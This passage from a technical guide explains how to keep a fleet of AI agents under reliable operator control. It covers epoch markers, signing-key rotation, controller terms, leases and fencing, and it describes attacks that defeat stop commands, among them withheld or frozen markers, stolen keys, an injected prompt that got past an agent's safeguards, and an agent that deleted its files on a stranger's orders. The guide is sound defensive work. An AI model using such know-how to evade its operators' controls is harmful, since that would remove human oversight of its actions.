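*Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one message for all participants. A service called the Epoch Bell signs a value, the epoch marker, and sends it to the participants, who start a new epoch when they receive it. The controller puts the latest marker in its commands, and A17 compares it with the latest one it has received. Only the Bell needs a clock. Participants can request markers, subscribe to them or listen for broadcasts.

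The proposal is an IETF draft, at version 05 since 3 July 2026, and its details are still changing. The March version lacked one of the marker types in this table, the epoclet:

| Marker type | Contents | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Time tag | The date and time | The latest time it has received |
| Timestamp record, in two encodings | The time, a serial number and other details from a timestamping authority | The latest time it has received |
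| Tick | One value with no meaning of its own | The ticks it currently accepts |
| Tick list | Several ticks, for use in order | The next unused tick for each sender |
| Counter | A whole number that always rises | The highest number it has accepted |
| Epoclet | The time in seconds, a key identifier, padding and a MAC | A shared secret key and a synchronised clock |

A counter is the best choice for most fleets because it lets A17 tell which of two markers is newer. Ticks have no order, so if an attacker sends A17 last week's tick with its valid signature, A17 can recognise it as old only by remembering every tick it has received. An expiry time in the signed message would help, and the May version of *Epoch Markers* includes a sample marker that is valid for 60 seconds. However, A17 needs a clock to check the expiry time.

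Tick lists suit slow or intermittent links, because an agent can receive its ticks in advance and use one for each exchange. But this also lets an intruder on A17 sign reports for ticks that are not yet due and leave them to be sent later.

The epoclet is for a controller or other service that runs on several servers. In ordinary challenge and response, the server that issued a nonce has to check the answer or share its records with the others. An epoclet needs no such record, because any server with the secret key can check its MAC and time, whichever server issued it. An epoclet takes 44 bytes: 32 for the MAC, 4 for the time, 1 for the key identifier and 7 for the encoding. Up to 20 bytes of padding can bring it to 64, the limit that many interfaces set for a challenge. The servers' clocks must agree, and an intruder on any one server can make epoclets that all the others accept.

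### How long a captured message stays valid

A receiver whose policy is to accept only the current epoch would wrongly reject a command signed just before a new marker arrives and delivered just after. Birkholz and colleagues therefore suggest an overlap, such as accepting both the current epoch and the one before it.

Suppose the Bell issues marker 12 at 14:05:00, marker 13 at 14:06:00 and marker 14 at 14:07:00. An attacker captures a command that the controller signed at 14:05:00, as soon as it received marker 12. A17 accepts epoch 12 as the current epoch until 14:06:00 and as the previous one until 14:07:00, so the command stays valid for 120 seconds. A command signed at 14:05:59 also becomes invalid at 14:07:00, after 61 seconds. The expiry time in the stop command would invalidate it sooner, but only at an agent with a clock it can trust.

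Slow networks need a wider window. Let T be the length of an epoch, and L the longest lag to allow for, counting both the message's own delivery and any difference in when the two ends receive their markers. By the time a message arrives, the receiver may have moved on by 1 + ⌊L/T⌋ epochs, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It must therefore accept

n = 2 + ⌊L/T⌋ epochs,

and a captured message can stay valid for up to n × T. With a lag of up to 25 seconds, the choices look like this:

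| Epoch length | Epochs accepted | Longest validity | Markers delivered to 500 agents in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 2 | 120 s | 720,000 |
| 30 s | 2 | 60 s | 1.4 million |
| 10 s | 4 | 40 s | 4.3 million |
| 1 s | 27 | 27 s | 43 million |

Cutting the epoch from 60 seconds to 30 halves the exposure, but cutting it from 10 seconds to 1 shortens the exposure by only 13 seconds and multiplies the traffic by ten. A17 must still allow enough time for the slowest genuine message to arrive before it rejects old ones. Sending markers at irregular times to make them less useful to an observer also requires a wider window.

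The controller may also receive marker 13 before A17 does, and then send A17 a command from an epoch whose marker A17 has not yet received. In their RATS architecture, Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the receiver hold such a message until the marker arrives, or that the sender try again. If the message is a stop command, A17 should hold it and immediately ask the Bell for the latest marker.

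The controller faces a similar problem with agents' reports. If it checks all 500 agents against the highest epoch that any of them has used, reports from distant agents can look stale once agents on fast links have moved to a newer epoch. The controller can avoid this by recording the highest epoch for each agent separately. The *Epoch Markers* draft warns that per-agent records can require a lot of storage, but at 8 bytes per agent, they take only 4 kilobytes for 500 agents.

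### Why a marker does not replace the nonce

Every message made in the same minute carries the same marker, whoever sends it. One marker can therefore serve 500 agents, but receivers can't use it to detect repeated messages. As with a timestamp alone, an attacker can deliver a captured command any number of times during those 120 seconds.

A17 therefore still needs a nonce in each command and a replay cache. It can delete a nonce once it no longer accepts the epoch in which the command arrived, so epochs, instead of the clock, limit the size of the cache. At 10 commands a second, the cache holds about 1,200 entries. It is more precise to file each nonce under the epoch given in the command, because any replayed copy carries that same epoch.

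The draft's text lets every receiver use a tick in many exchanges, but its table of format registrations defines a tick as a nonce that each participant can use only once. An agent that receives several commands a minute needs to be able to reuse a tick.

A marker also shows the controller only roughly when A17 made a report. Suppose A17 signs "all normal" at the start of epoch 12 and an intruder takes over A17 ten seconds later. The intruder can hold back the report and send it near the end of the window, when it is no longer true. For important reports, the controller should send its own nonce and require A17 to sign it along with the marker. The Bell can still give everyone the same marker.

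### Key epochs in DTLS and Messaging Layer Security

*The Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, from the IETF, uses an epoch number to identify the keys that protect a record. Epoch 0 covers the opening messages, which are unencrypted. Epoch 1 is for early data, epoch 2 for the rest of the handshake and epoch 3 for the first application data. The epoch number then goes up by one each time the keys change.

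The record count restarts at zero in each epoch, so the receiver keeps a separate sliding window for each one. Otherwise, record 5 of epoch 4 would look like a replay of record 5 of epoch 3.

To save space, an encrypted record carries only the last two bits of its epoch number, so epochs 3 and 7 look the same. The receiver chooses the most recent epoch that matches. To keep that choice unambiguous, a sender must wait for the other end to acknowledge a key update before it uses the new keys or starts another update. The receiver must keep the old keys until it has decrypted something with the new ones. It may keep them longer to read late records, up to a limit borrowed from TCP, normally two minutes.

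This handover had a flaw, according to slides from an IETF meeting. The sender could change keys once the receiver acknowledged the update, even if another message sent under the old keys was still missing. That message had to be resent under the old keys, which the receiver might already have deleted. Under the proposed fix, the sender changes keys only after the receiver has acknowledged the update and all earlier messages, and sends no new handshake messages under the old keys after the update. Rescorla (2025), in *RFC 9147-bis*, listed the key-update corrections among the uncontroversial changes to the specification, though questions about acknowledgements at epoch boundaries remained. The revision was still a draft in July 2026.

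Starting a new epoch doesn't always stop an attacker who has stolen the old secret. IETF's *Extended Key Update for TLS* (2025) points out that the ordinary key update in TLS 1.3 computes the new secret from the old one alone, so the attacker can make the same calculation and follow every later update. Another Diffie-Hellman exchange fixes this by adding new secret material. Tschofenig, Tüxen and colleagues were still working on a standard way to do that within an open connection in *Extended Key Update for Transport Layer Security (TLS) 1.3* (2026). A controller that closes each connection every hour, when the agent's certificate expires, gets a new exchange anyway.

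Messaging Layer Security (MLS) lets a group of two to several thousand members share encryption keys, and each epoch has new secrets. Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, in *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol*, define an epoch as a state of the group in which a specific set of members holds the same secrets. The group starts at epoch 0. A member proposes to add or remove someone or to replace a key, and a message called a Commit puts the proposals into effect and raises the epoch number by one.

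Suppose the controller and its 500 agents form such a group at epoch 40, and the operator discovers an intruder on A18. The controller proposes to remove A18 and sends a Commit containing new secret material, encrypted so that only the remaining members can read it. In epoch 41, A18 can no longer decrypt messages to the group. MLS arranges the members in a tree, so the work required for such a change grows with the logarithm of the group's size. At best, the controller encrypts the new material about nine times instead of 499.

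Barnes and colleagues also recommend that members replace their own keys regularly, usually every few hours or days, and that the group eventually remove members that don't. In MLS, the application decides who may remove whom. On a control plane, only the controller should be able to remove members, because otherwise an intruder on A18 could evict the other agents.

### Replacing the controller's signing key

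The key that signs commands needs the same kind of handover, with 500 receivers instead of one. The rule is that receivers learn the new key first, the sender switches next, and receivers delete the old key last. To replace K3 with K4:

1. The controller generates K4 independently of K3.
2. An authority whose own key stays offline signs an announcement with K4's public key, its purpose, its place in the sequence and its end date.
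3. The controller sends the announcement to all 500 agents, along with a harmless test command signed with K4.
4. Each agent saves K4, checks the test command and reports success. It now accepts both keys.
5. When every agent has reported, the controller starts signing with K4 only.
6. The controller waits until no command signed with K3 can still be valid. With a lifetime of 60 seconds and clocks up to 5 seconds apart, that takes 65 seconds.
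7. The authority signs a notice that retires K3. Each agent deletes K3 and records that it must never accept a key earlier than K4.
8. The controller sends each agent a test command signed with K3, checks that the agent rejects it, and destroys the private key.

Step 4 includes a test because an agent may acknowledge the announcement and then fail to install the key. The signature in step 2 must come from the offline authority. If K3 could authorise its own successor, anyone who stole K3 could announce their own key, and the rotation would lock out the real controller.

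Offline agents are the main practical difficulty. If 498 agents report success and two don't, waiting for those two keeps K3 valid at all 500. It is better to retire K3 at a set deadline and have the two missing agents fetch the authority's signed announcement when they return. They already trust the authority's key, so they can verify the announcement without K3.

### What a stolen signing key permits

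A thief who has copied K3 can write new commands to any of the 500 agents until K3's epoch ends. The replay checks don't prevent this, because the thief can give each command a fresh nonce, the current epoch and valid times. The thief can restart job 42 with the faulty selection rule, lift A17's limits, or tell every agent to stop. They also need a way to deliver the commands, and write access to the queue is enough.

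If the organisation uses a separate key for each purpose, the thief still can't read TLS-protected traffic, sign reports as A17, issue epoch markers or announce a new signing key.

Regular rotation limits the damage from a key theft that nobody notices. If the controller changes its key every 30 days, a thief can use a stolen key for at most 30 days, and for 15 on average if the theft is equally likely on any day. Daily changes cut the average to 12 hours. Rotation achieves little if the thief still has access to the controller and can copy the new key as well. A hardware module that signs without releasing the key prevents copying, but an intruder on the controller can still use the module to sign messages.

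When the operator knows that K3 has been stolen, the authority should announce K4 and retire K3 in the same message, with no overlap. Commands in transit will fail, and agents that miss the message will reject the controller until they fetch it. But losing control of some agents for a few minutes is usually less harmful than letting the thief control all of them.

Retiring K3 does not undo what the thief has already ordered. A17 may still have the limits that the thief set, and other systems may still accept credentials that agents obtained on the thief's orders. The operator should send every agent a complete policy signed with K4, review the running jobs and cancel those credentials. Logged commands signed with K3 also stop being good evidence, unless a separate record shows that they existed before the theft.

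### Terms of office for controllers

An organisation with a spare controller can end up with two that are active at the same time. Suppose controller A holds term 7 and controller B is the spare:

| Time | Event | Highest term A17 has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:50 | The operator, who thinks job 42 is slow, tells A to restart it; A freezes before sending the command | 7 |
| 14:04:20 | The election servers give up on A and appoint B for term 8 | 7 |
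| 14:04:25 | B sends A17 proof of its appointment | 8 |
| 14:05:00 | The operator has noticed the faulty selection rule, and B sends "stop job 42" | 8 |
| 14:05:20 | A recovers and sends "restart job 42", with term 7 | 8 |

A's command is genuine. A signed it a moment ago with its own valid key and included a new nonce and the current epoch. Only the term shows that A is no longer in charge. A17 rejects the command because its term, 7, is lower than B's term, 8, and returns B's proof of appointment so that A stops acting as controller.

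The idea comes from consensus protocols, which let a group of servers agree on a sequence of decisions even if some of them fail. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes a popular one, Raft. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each of which begins with an election. A candidate needs votes from a majority of the servers to become leader, and each server votes at most once per term. Any two majorities share at least one server, so no term can have two leaders. Servers reject requests from earlier terms, and a leader steps down when it receives a message with a later term number.

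Raft assumes that servers may crash but don't send false messages, which isn't safe to assume on a network with an attacker. The proof of appointment should therefore be a signed statement of the term, the controller's name and its public key. If there are five election servers, A17 can require signatures from three of them, so that neither a controller nor a single compromised election server can start a term.

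A Raft leader that loses contact with the majority can't complete any decision, but an agent obeys its controller without consulting the other agents. So if A18 can reach A but not B, it has never seen term 8 and will carry out A's late commands.

Storage systems solve this problem with fencing, in which the system that holds the data does its own check of the number. In *How to do distributed locking*, Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that gets permission to write to a file, with token number 33, and then freezes. Its permission expires, and a second program writes to the file with token 34. When the first program recovers and tries to write, the storage system rejects token 33 because it has already processed a write with token 34.

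On the control plane, A18 would attach the controller's term to each request it makes to the customer database. B registers term 8 with the database before giving any orders, and from then on the database refuses deletions made under term 7. B therefore has to reach one database instead of 500 agents. The database must check B's proof of appointment, and A18's requests must include the signed command as evidence of their term. Fencing doesn't protect systems that can't perform the check, such as an outside email service, so A's authority over those has to expire on a timer, without any message from B.

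A new controller may also reuse numbers that the old one assigned. If A froze just after issuing version 19 of a policy, B may have no record of that version and may issue a different version 19. A17 should compare terms first and versions second, so that version 1 from term 8 replaces version 19 from term 7. B should also query each agent for the commands it has accepted and the jobs it is running, because the end of A's term does not stop jobs that A already started.

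### Withheld and delayed markers

An attacker who blocks markers 13 and later keeps A17 in epoch 12. A17 then rejects new commands, because they come from epochs it hasn't learned about, but keeps accepting old ones. It can still recognise commands it has already carried out, because their nonces remain in its replay cache. But if the attacker also withheld a command at 14:05, they can deliver it hours later and A17 will obey it.

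Numbered markers help A17 notice a gap once a later marker arrives. If no markers get through, A17 needs a timer, which only has to measure elapsed time, and should stop accepting commands when a marker is well overdue. A17 should also state its epoch in each heartbeat. With heartbeats every 30 seconds, the controller would discover within about half a minute of marker 13 that A17 was still in epoch 12, or that its heartbeats had stopped.

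Delay is harder to detect. If the attacker holds every marker for ten minutes, markers reach A17 in order and at the normal rate, but each is ten minutes out of date. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge in the RATS architecture that a transport that detects dropped and reordered messages does not prevent this attack. A17 can detect the delay by sending the Bell a random nonce from time to time and asking for a marker that includes it. If the signed answer arrives within two seconds, the marker in it is at most two seconds out of date. The *Epoch Markers* draft requires at least 64 bits of randomness in such a nonce.

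### Agents that forget their highest epoch

Suppose A17 restarts with no record of the epochs and terms it has seen. An attacker sends it last week's marker 12 and the proof that A was appointed for term 7. Both have valid signatures, so A17 treats them as current and will accept old commands from that epoch and term.

A17 should save each new number to disk before it obeys any command that carries it, as Raft servers do with their terms. If A17 runs in the cloud, an operator may restore it from an old copy of its machine or start it in a new container with an empty disk. So whenever A17 starts, it should also obtain the current marker, term and signing key in answers that include a new nonce it generated, and refuse commands until it has all three. Some machines also have a security chip with a counter that can't go backwards, which lets A17 detect a restored old copy.

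A DTLS client that reboots can safely restart at epoch 0, because the new handshake produces new keys. But the server must keep the old connection until the client has proved it can receive replies or has completed the handshake. Otherwise, an attacker could disconnect any client by forging its first message.

### Enormous epoch numbers

The rule that A17 must never go back to a lower term makes a new attack possible. Suppose agents accept a new term from any controller with a valid key, and a thief with A's key announces term 2⁶⁴ − 1, the highest number that fits in the field. Every agent that receives it records it and rejects B's term 8, and B has no higher term to announce.

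Faults can cause a milder form of this. In basic Raft, a server that has lost contact with the others keeps calling elections, raising its term each time. When it reconnects, its higher term forces a healthy leader to step down. A common remedy, pre-vote, makes the server check that a majority would support it before it raises its term.

If the right to start a term is separate from the right to command, a thief who has only a controller's key cannot start a term. As a second barrier, agents can limit how far a number may jump. For example, A17 might accept a term at most 100 higher than the last. A thief would then need more than 10¹⁷ announcements to exhaust the numbers, and the real controller could always go higher. Time markers need a larger limit, because an agent offline for a month misses about 43,000 one-minute epochs.

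If the election servers' keys are stolen, the operator can recover by having the offline authority issue new keys and declare that terms signed with them outrank all earlier ones. A17 then compares the key epoch first and the term second, so term 1 under the new keys replaces term 2⁶⁴ − 1 under the old ones. The reset must also have a number that A17 saves, or an attacker could replay it.

### A compromised Epoch Bell

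An intruder with the Bell's key can sign markers that every agent accepts as fresh. The intruder can keep withheld commands valid by issuing no new markers or repeating the same one. They can also issue markers so fast that genuine commands go stale before they arrive, or send different markers to different agents so that some agents reject commands that others accept.

With ticks, the intruder can also replay old commands. They issue a few new ticks, wait for the agents to delete the nonces of the earlier epoch, and then reissue that epoch's tick. The agents will then accept any command recorded in that epoch a second time. A counter prevents this because agents refuse to go back to a lower number.

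If A17 accepts the Bell's key only for markers, the intruder still can't write commands and can only change which genuine commands A17 treats as fresh. For this reason, the Bell should not run on the controller or use the controller's key. Birkholz and colleagues recommend storing the Bell's keys securely, replacing them regularly, having a way to revoke them, and setting the Bell's clock from a trustworthy source. They also advise fixing in advance which Bell and which marker types receivers accept, so that an attacker can't make them use a weaker type.

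An operator can go beyond the draft by running three Bells with separate keys and administrators, all counting minutes from the same starting time. A17 keeps the latest number from each and uses the middle one. If two Bells report 14, the middle number is 14 whether a compromised third Bell reports zero or a billion. An attacker would have to compromise two Bells to choose the epoch, but someone who can block A17's connections to the uncompromised Bells can still keep A17's epoch from advancing.

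## Deciding what an agent does when it cannot reach its controller

An attacker can still block the command "stop job 42" even if a signature lets agent A17 detect forgery or alteration and a nonce lets it reject a replayed copy. A17 therefore needs a fixed rule for what to do when it cannot reach its controller.

The rule can't depend on the cause of the break, because A17 can't tell an attack from a fault. A cut cable, a crashed gateway and an attacker who drops every packet all leave A17 with no messages. An unsigned notice of maintenance could come from the attacker, and if signed messages were getting through, A17 would not be cut off. A17 can measure only how long it has gone without contact.

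### The limits of confirmation

Suppose the operator wants to move job 42 from A17 to agent A18. A17 should stop only if A18 is going to take over, and the controller should start A18 only if A17 is going to stop. The controller proposes the move and A17 agrees. But A17's reply may get lost, so A17 waits for a confirmation before it stops. The confirmation may get lost too, so the controller waits for another reply before it starts A18, and so on.

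This is the two generals problem, a thought experiment from the 1970s. Two armies must attack together, but their generals can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. No exchange of messages can solve this problem. If one could, there would be a shortest exchange that works. The sender of its last message can't know whether it arrived, so the sender acts the same way in either case. The receiver has to match the sender, so the receiver must also act the same way in either case. The last message is therefore unnecessary, so a shorter exchange would also work, which is a contradiction.

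An ordinary stop command is easier because only the controller needs to be certain, and a single signed acknowledgement from A17, if it arrives, is enough.

*Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) proves that a partitioned system can't both answer every request and always return the latest value. The proof divides a network into two parts that can't communicate. Someone writes a new value in one part, and someone else then reads the value in the other. If every request must get an answer, the reader gets the old value, because the change hasn't reached that part. If the system must never return an old value, the reader has to wait. On the control plane, the operator's decision to stop job 42 is the write, and A17's check that it may continue is the read. A17 can act on permission that may be out of date,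 or it can wait.

Timers help with this choice but don't remove it. A machine without a clock can't tell a lost message from a slow one, but if it has a timer and knows the maximum delivery time, it can treat a late message as lost. Gilbert and Lynch show that a system can then give correct answers whenever all messages arrive, and can limit how long old values remain after the connection returns.

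### Stopping, continuing and the courses between

If agents stop whenever they are cut off, anyone who can block the controller's connection can halt all 500 without having a key. If they keep running, the same attacker can keep a stop command from reaching them for as long as the block lasts, so A17 would continue deleting current records.

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) describes a design for regulated work, such as calculating children's cancer drug doses, in which an agent confirms its policy once per epoch and halts if a partition outlasts the epoch. An epoch lasts 60 seconds in the medical example. Sharma argues that halting is strictly preferable to acting on a policy that may be out of date. This is convincing if a doctor can calculate the dose instead, but less so if nobody can replace the agent at short notice.

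Between the two extremes, an agent can finish its current step, keep only low-risk permissions, or move to a safe state, which isn't always the same as switching off:

| Agent's work | Behaviour when cut off |
|---|---|
| Deleting customer records | Finish the current batch, then stop |
| Answering staff questions from a read-only database | Continue for an hour, then stop |
| Paying invoices | Start no new payments, but check whether those already sent went through |
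| Controlling the temperature of a cold store | Hand control to a simple thermostat |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, takes a similar approach. If stopping an agent completely would cause significant loss, the proposal allows its permissions to be narrowed instead of ended, on terms the parties agree in advance.

An agent should never gain a permission by losing its connection. Suppose A17 normally needs approval for large payments but may skip it when the approver is unreachable, so that urgent bills get paid. An attacker then only has to cut the link to get a large payment through. Ordinary code should also determine whether A17 is disconnected and what it may still do, because an AI model might find a reason to make an exception.

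A second network route makes partitions harder to cause, but A17 must check commands on that route as strictly as on the first. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrative rights on the orders of a stranger who had only changed their display name to match the owner's.

### Leases step by step

A lease limits how long A17 can act on old permission. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method for computers that keep local copies of files. A server might grant a workstation a 10-second lease on a file, during which the server would not change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation became unreachable, the server would wait for the lease to expire and then change the file.

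On the control plane, the lease is permission to act. With a 30-second lease, it works like this:

1. A17 generates a random nonce, starts a timer and sends the controller a signed renewal request containing the nonce.
2. The controller decides whether A17 may continue. If so, it signs a reply containing the nonce and the length of the lease, and starts its own timer as it sends the reply.
3. A17 checks the signature and the nonce. It may now act until its timer from step 1 reaches 30 seconds.
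4. A17 repeats this every 10 seconds. It starts a batch of deletions only if it can finish before the lease expires.
5. To stop A17, the controller refuses to renew the lease. If it can't reach A17, it waits until the lease must have expired.

The controller has to wait slightly longer than 30 seconds, because the two timers may run at different speeds. Suppose each is accurate to within 1%. If A17's timer is 1% slow, it takes 30 / 0.99 = 30.3 seconds to count to 30. If the controller's is 1% fast, it counts 30.3 × 1.01 = 30.6 seconds in that time. The controller must therefore wait until its own timer shows

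30 × 1.01 / 0.99 ≈ 30.6 seconds.

Here is the calculation applied to job 42:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:04:50.0 | A17 sends a renewal request and starts its timer |
| 14:04:50.1 | The controller grants 30 seconds and starts its timer |
| 14:04:55.0 | The attacker cuts the link |
| 14:05:00.0 | The operator orders the stop, but the command doesn't arrive; A17's next renewal request also fails |
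| 14:05:20.0 | A17's lease expires, or at 14:05:20.3 if its timer is slow |
| 14:05:20.7 | The controller can assume that A17 has stopped, and can give the corrected job to A18 |

A17 and its controller don't need to agree on the time of day. Gray and Cheriton point out that a lease stated as a duration requires only a known limit on the clocks' drift rate. An attacker who falsifies A17's date and time therefore can't extend the lease. A slow timer at A17 or a fast one at the controller is dangerous if the error exceeds the allowance, while the opposite errors only make A17 stop early. A17's timer must also keep counting while its machine is suspended, which some timers don't do.

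If the controller restarts without a record of its leases, it should wait for the longest lease it could have granted to expire before it reassigns any work. A replacement controller should do the same for its predecessor's leases.

Leases also defeat an attacker who blocks only the stop command. Once the operator orders the stop, the controller refuses to renew A17's permission for job 42 and includes the stop command in its reply. The job stops when A17 receives that reply or, if the attacker blocks it, when the lease expires.

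### Delayed replies

Suppose A17 starts its timer when it receives the controller's reply, as a programmer could easily write it. A17 sends a request at 14:04:30 and the controller grants it immediately, but the attacker holds the reply for 20 seconds. A17 receives it at 14:04:50 and works for 30 more seconds, until 14:05:20. The controller assumes that A17 stopped at about 14:05:01 and starts A18, so both agents run the job for 19 seconds. If the attacker holds the reply for ten minutes, A17 starts work again long after the controller has given the job to A18.

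Gray and Cheriton shorten the holder's lease to allow for the time a message normally takes to arrive. This works for ordinary networks, but an attacker can delay a message for any length of time.

A17 avoids this problem by starting its timer when it makes the request. A17's nonce doesn't exist until then, so the controller can't have granted the lease before A17's timer started. In the example, A17 stops at 14:05:00 however late the reply arrives, and if the reply takes more than 30 seconds, A17 gets no time under the lease. If the attacker delays the request, the controller's timer starts later, so A17 still stops before that timer runs out. The nonce also prevents the attacker from extending the lease with a recorded reply, as in any challenge-response exchange.

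### Enforcing the lease outside the agent

If only A17's own software checks the lease, an intruder on A17 can remove the check. *The Law of Stop* argues that a stop must depend on controls the agent can't alter, disable or bypass. The customer database should therefore check the lease too.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, describes a way to do this for agents that create other agents. The parent regularly signs a heartbeat, and each child has to include a recent one whenever it uses its credentials. The system that receives the request needs only the parent's public key and a roughly correct clock, so it can check the heartbeat without contacting anyone. After the parent stops, a child's credentials work for at most

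freshness window + heartbeat interval + clock error.

Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and gives a worst case of 40 seconds, compared with an hour for the baseline access tokens. In a test with real language models, a prompt injection bypassed the agents' own safeguards but led to no tool calls after revocation. The method doesn't help against a thief who has the key that signs the heartbeats, because the thief can keep producing them.

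A blocked heartbeat has the same effect as a revoked credential, so this design also stops agents during a partition. Deochake allows a grace period to reduce false refusals, but this also lets an agent that the operator is trying to stop run for longer.

Work that A17 started may continue elsewhere even after the lease expires. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. A message the agent had already queued can still cause another program to act. In the paper's tests, an action scheduled before the stop still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and one that only withdrew its authority. The receiving system rejected the action in two runs that also placed a barrier there.

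Zhu and Wang classify a shutdown as complete, incomplete or indeterminate, and never treat a timeout as proof of completion. The operator's screen should likewise show job 42 as "unknown" until the database confirms that it is refusing A17's requests and has none waiting.

### Choosing the length of a lease

A short lease limits the damage A17 can do after the operator decides to stop it, but makes A17 stop during brief, harmless outages. The operator can choose a length in four steps:

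1. Estimate the harm per minute and decide how much is tolerable. If A17 deletes 600 records a minute and staff can restore 500 from backup without much trouble, the lease can last at most 50 seconds, or 49 after allowing for a slow timer.
2. Measure normal outages. Suppose 99% last less than 15 seconds.
3. Choose how often to renew. An outage may begin just before a renewal, so the lease must cover the renewal interval, the outage and a successful retry. With renewals every 10 seconds and 2 seconds for the retry, that makes 10 + 15 + 2 = 27 seconds.
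4. Check the load. If 500 agents renew every 10 seconds, the controller receives 50 requests and sends 50 replies a second. At the Ed25519 speeds given earlier, the signatures take under 4 milliseconds of processor time per second.

Any length from 27 to 49 seconds meets these requirements. The table shows the alternatives if each agent renews three times per lease:

| Lease | Most records deleted after the decision to stop | Longest outage A17 can work through | Renewal messages per second |
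|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 101 | 5 s | 300 |
| 30 s | 303 | 18 s | 100 |
| 60 s | 606 | 38 s | 50 |
| 5 min | 3,030 | 198 s | 10 |

Asking permission before every action, as agents do in Oswal and Cadeddu's system, amounts to a lease of zero length. If each of the 500 agents acts once a second, that takes 1,000 messages a second. Gray and Cheriton give a formula for agents that renew only when they need to act and their lease has expired. For N agents that each act R times a second with a lease of t seconds, the controller handles

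2NR / (1 + Rt)

messages a second, or about 32 with a 30-second lease. Renewing on a schedule costs three times as much, but A17 then has at least 20 seconds left when an outage begins.

Sometimes no lease length satisfies both limits, for example when outages often last two minutes. The operator can then add a network route, accept more interruptions or reduce the harm per minute, perhaps by having A17 mark records for deletion and delete them later. Different permissions can also have different leases, such as ten minutes for reading records and 30 seconds for deleting them.

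These calculations assume that A17 works at its normal speed. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) points out that the number of actions after revocation is the agent's speed multiplied by the length of the lease, and proposes limiting the number of actions rather than the time. In a simulation with 100 actions per time step, a lease of 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised actions, while a limit of 50 actions allowed 50. These results follow from the formulas, so they illustrate the argument but do not test it on a real system.

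An action limit works best together with a lease, since a slow agent could otherwise still have actions left a week later. If the database accepts at most 300 deletions per lease, A17 can work normally, but a fault that makes it run ten times as fast will cause 300 deletions instead of 3,000. The limit offers little protection if a single action can delete the whole database.

### Freeze attacks

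An attacker can also leave the connection working but deliver only old information. The *Security* page of The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, calls this an indefinite freeze attack. The attacker keeps presenting files the receiver has already seen, so the receiver never learns of new ones. The same attack works on a control plane.

Suppose A17 checks a file server every minute for its latest policy. The operator has issued version 19, which lowers A17's limits, but the attacker keeps returning version 18. The signature is valid, and the version number is no lower than the one A17 already has, so A17 finds nothing wrong. Withholding epoch markers has a similar effect.

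If the policy's signing key stays offline for safety, nobody can sign a new copy every minute, so the policy itself can't have a very short expiry time. The Update Framework solves this with a separate short-lived statement, which an automated service signs with its own key. On the control plane, the statement might give the latest policy version as 19, include a hash of that policy and expire at 14:06. If the attacker delivers this statement with version 18, the hash doesn't match. If the attacker replays an earlier statement, it soon expires, and A17 reports a possible freeze attack.

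The key for these statements has to be online, where an intruder is more likely to steal it. A thief could use it to prolong the freeze, but not to write a policy. A17 needs a reasonably accurate clock to check the expiry time. An agent without one can get the version number and hash in its lease renewal, where the agent's own nonce shows that they are recent.

The Update Framework's specification states that an attacker on the network can always prevent an update, and requires only that the receiver detect the problem. Detecting the problem doesn't reveal its cause. In June 2026, a user of Joomla, software for running websites, reported that Joomla had refused an update because the timestamp file had expired, then wrote three days later that the problem was gone. A late signature seems more likely than an attack, but either would have produced the same error message.

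### Revocation checks that fail open

A certificate check can fail in much the same way. Suppose an intruder steals A17's private key and the organisation revokes the certificate. When the intruder connects as A17, the controller asks a revocation server whether the certificate is still valid. If the server doesn't answer, the controller must accept or reject the connection. Accepting it, which is called failing open, keeps agents connected when the server breaks down. But it also lets an intruder who can block the query use the revoked certificate, which the check was meant to prevent.

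Rejecting the connection (failing closed) lets anyone who can block access to the revocation server stop every agent from connecting. Deochake notes more generally that revocation checks depend on reaching a central authority, so they offer no guarantee during a network partition.

An agent can check a downloaded list of revoked certificates without a connection, but the list is open to a freeze attack. If the authority signs a list on Monday that is valid for a week, an attacker who blocks newer lists can hide a revocation made on Tuesday until the following Monday.

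The remedy is again a short-lived signed statement, this time that A17's certificate is still valid. A17 can obtain a recent one and present it during the TLS handshake, a method called stapling. The controller must reject any certificate that arrives without the statement, or the thief can leave it out. Short-lived certificates achieve the same result more simply. A certificate that lasts an hour is in effect a one-hour lease on A17's identity, and the shorter lease on its permission to act limits the damage before the certificate expires.

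### Reconnection

When the link returns at 14:30, A17 may receive 25 minutes of delayed messages at once, perhaps in an order that an attacker has chosen. It should not work through them to catch up. A17 and the controller should do the following:

1. A17 opens a new TLS connection and, as after a restart, uses a new nonce to obtain the current epoch, controller's term and signing key. It also asks for the policy version, and compares all four with its own.
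2. A17 discards every waiting command that has expired or belongs to an epoch it no longer accepts. The controller reissues those it still wants, with new times but the same command identifiers, so that A17 doesn't carry out any of them twice.
3. A17 sends a signed, numbered list of what it did while cut off, with the lease and policy version that applied to each action.
4. The controller compares the list with other evidence, such as the database's log, and settles the status of each job.
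5. The controller grants a new lease. Only then does A17 resume work.

*HearthNet* (2026), a system of AI agents for smart homes, follows similar rules. If an agent returns with an expired lease or a command based on an old record of the home's state, the lead agent rejects it. The returning agent must update its records and request new permission. The lead agent sorts a failed agent's tasks into confirmed, in progress and blocked. It reissues those in progress only if another working agent can do them and get a new lease.

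Agents that use lists of ticks as epoch markers also need rules for handling missing ticks and resynchronising. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that each system define these rules.

The controller should not treat a missed deadline or a gap in A17's messages as evidence of misconduct. The Verified Execution Trace assigns blame on the assumption that messages are delivered reliably, and a partition breaks that assumption. Gaps in the numbered list from step 3 are more suspicious, because A17 kept that list itself.

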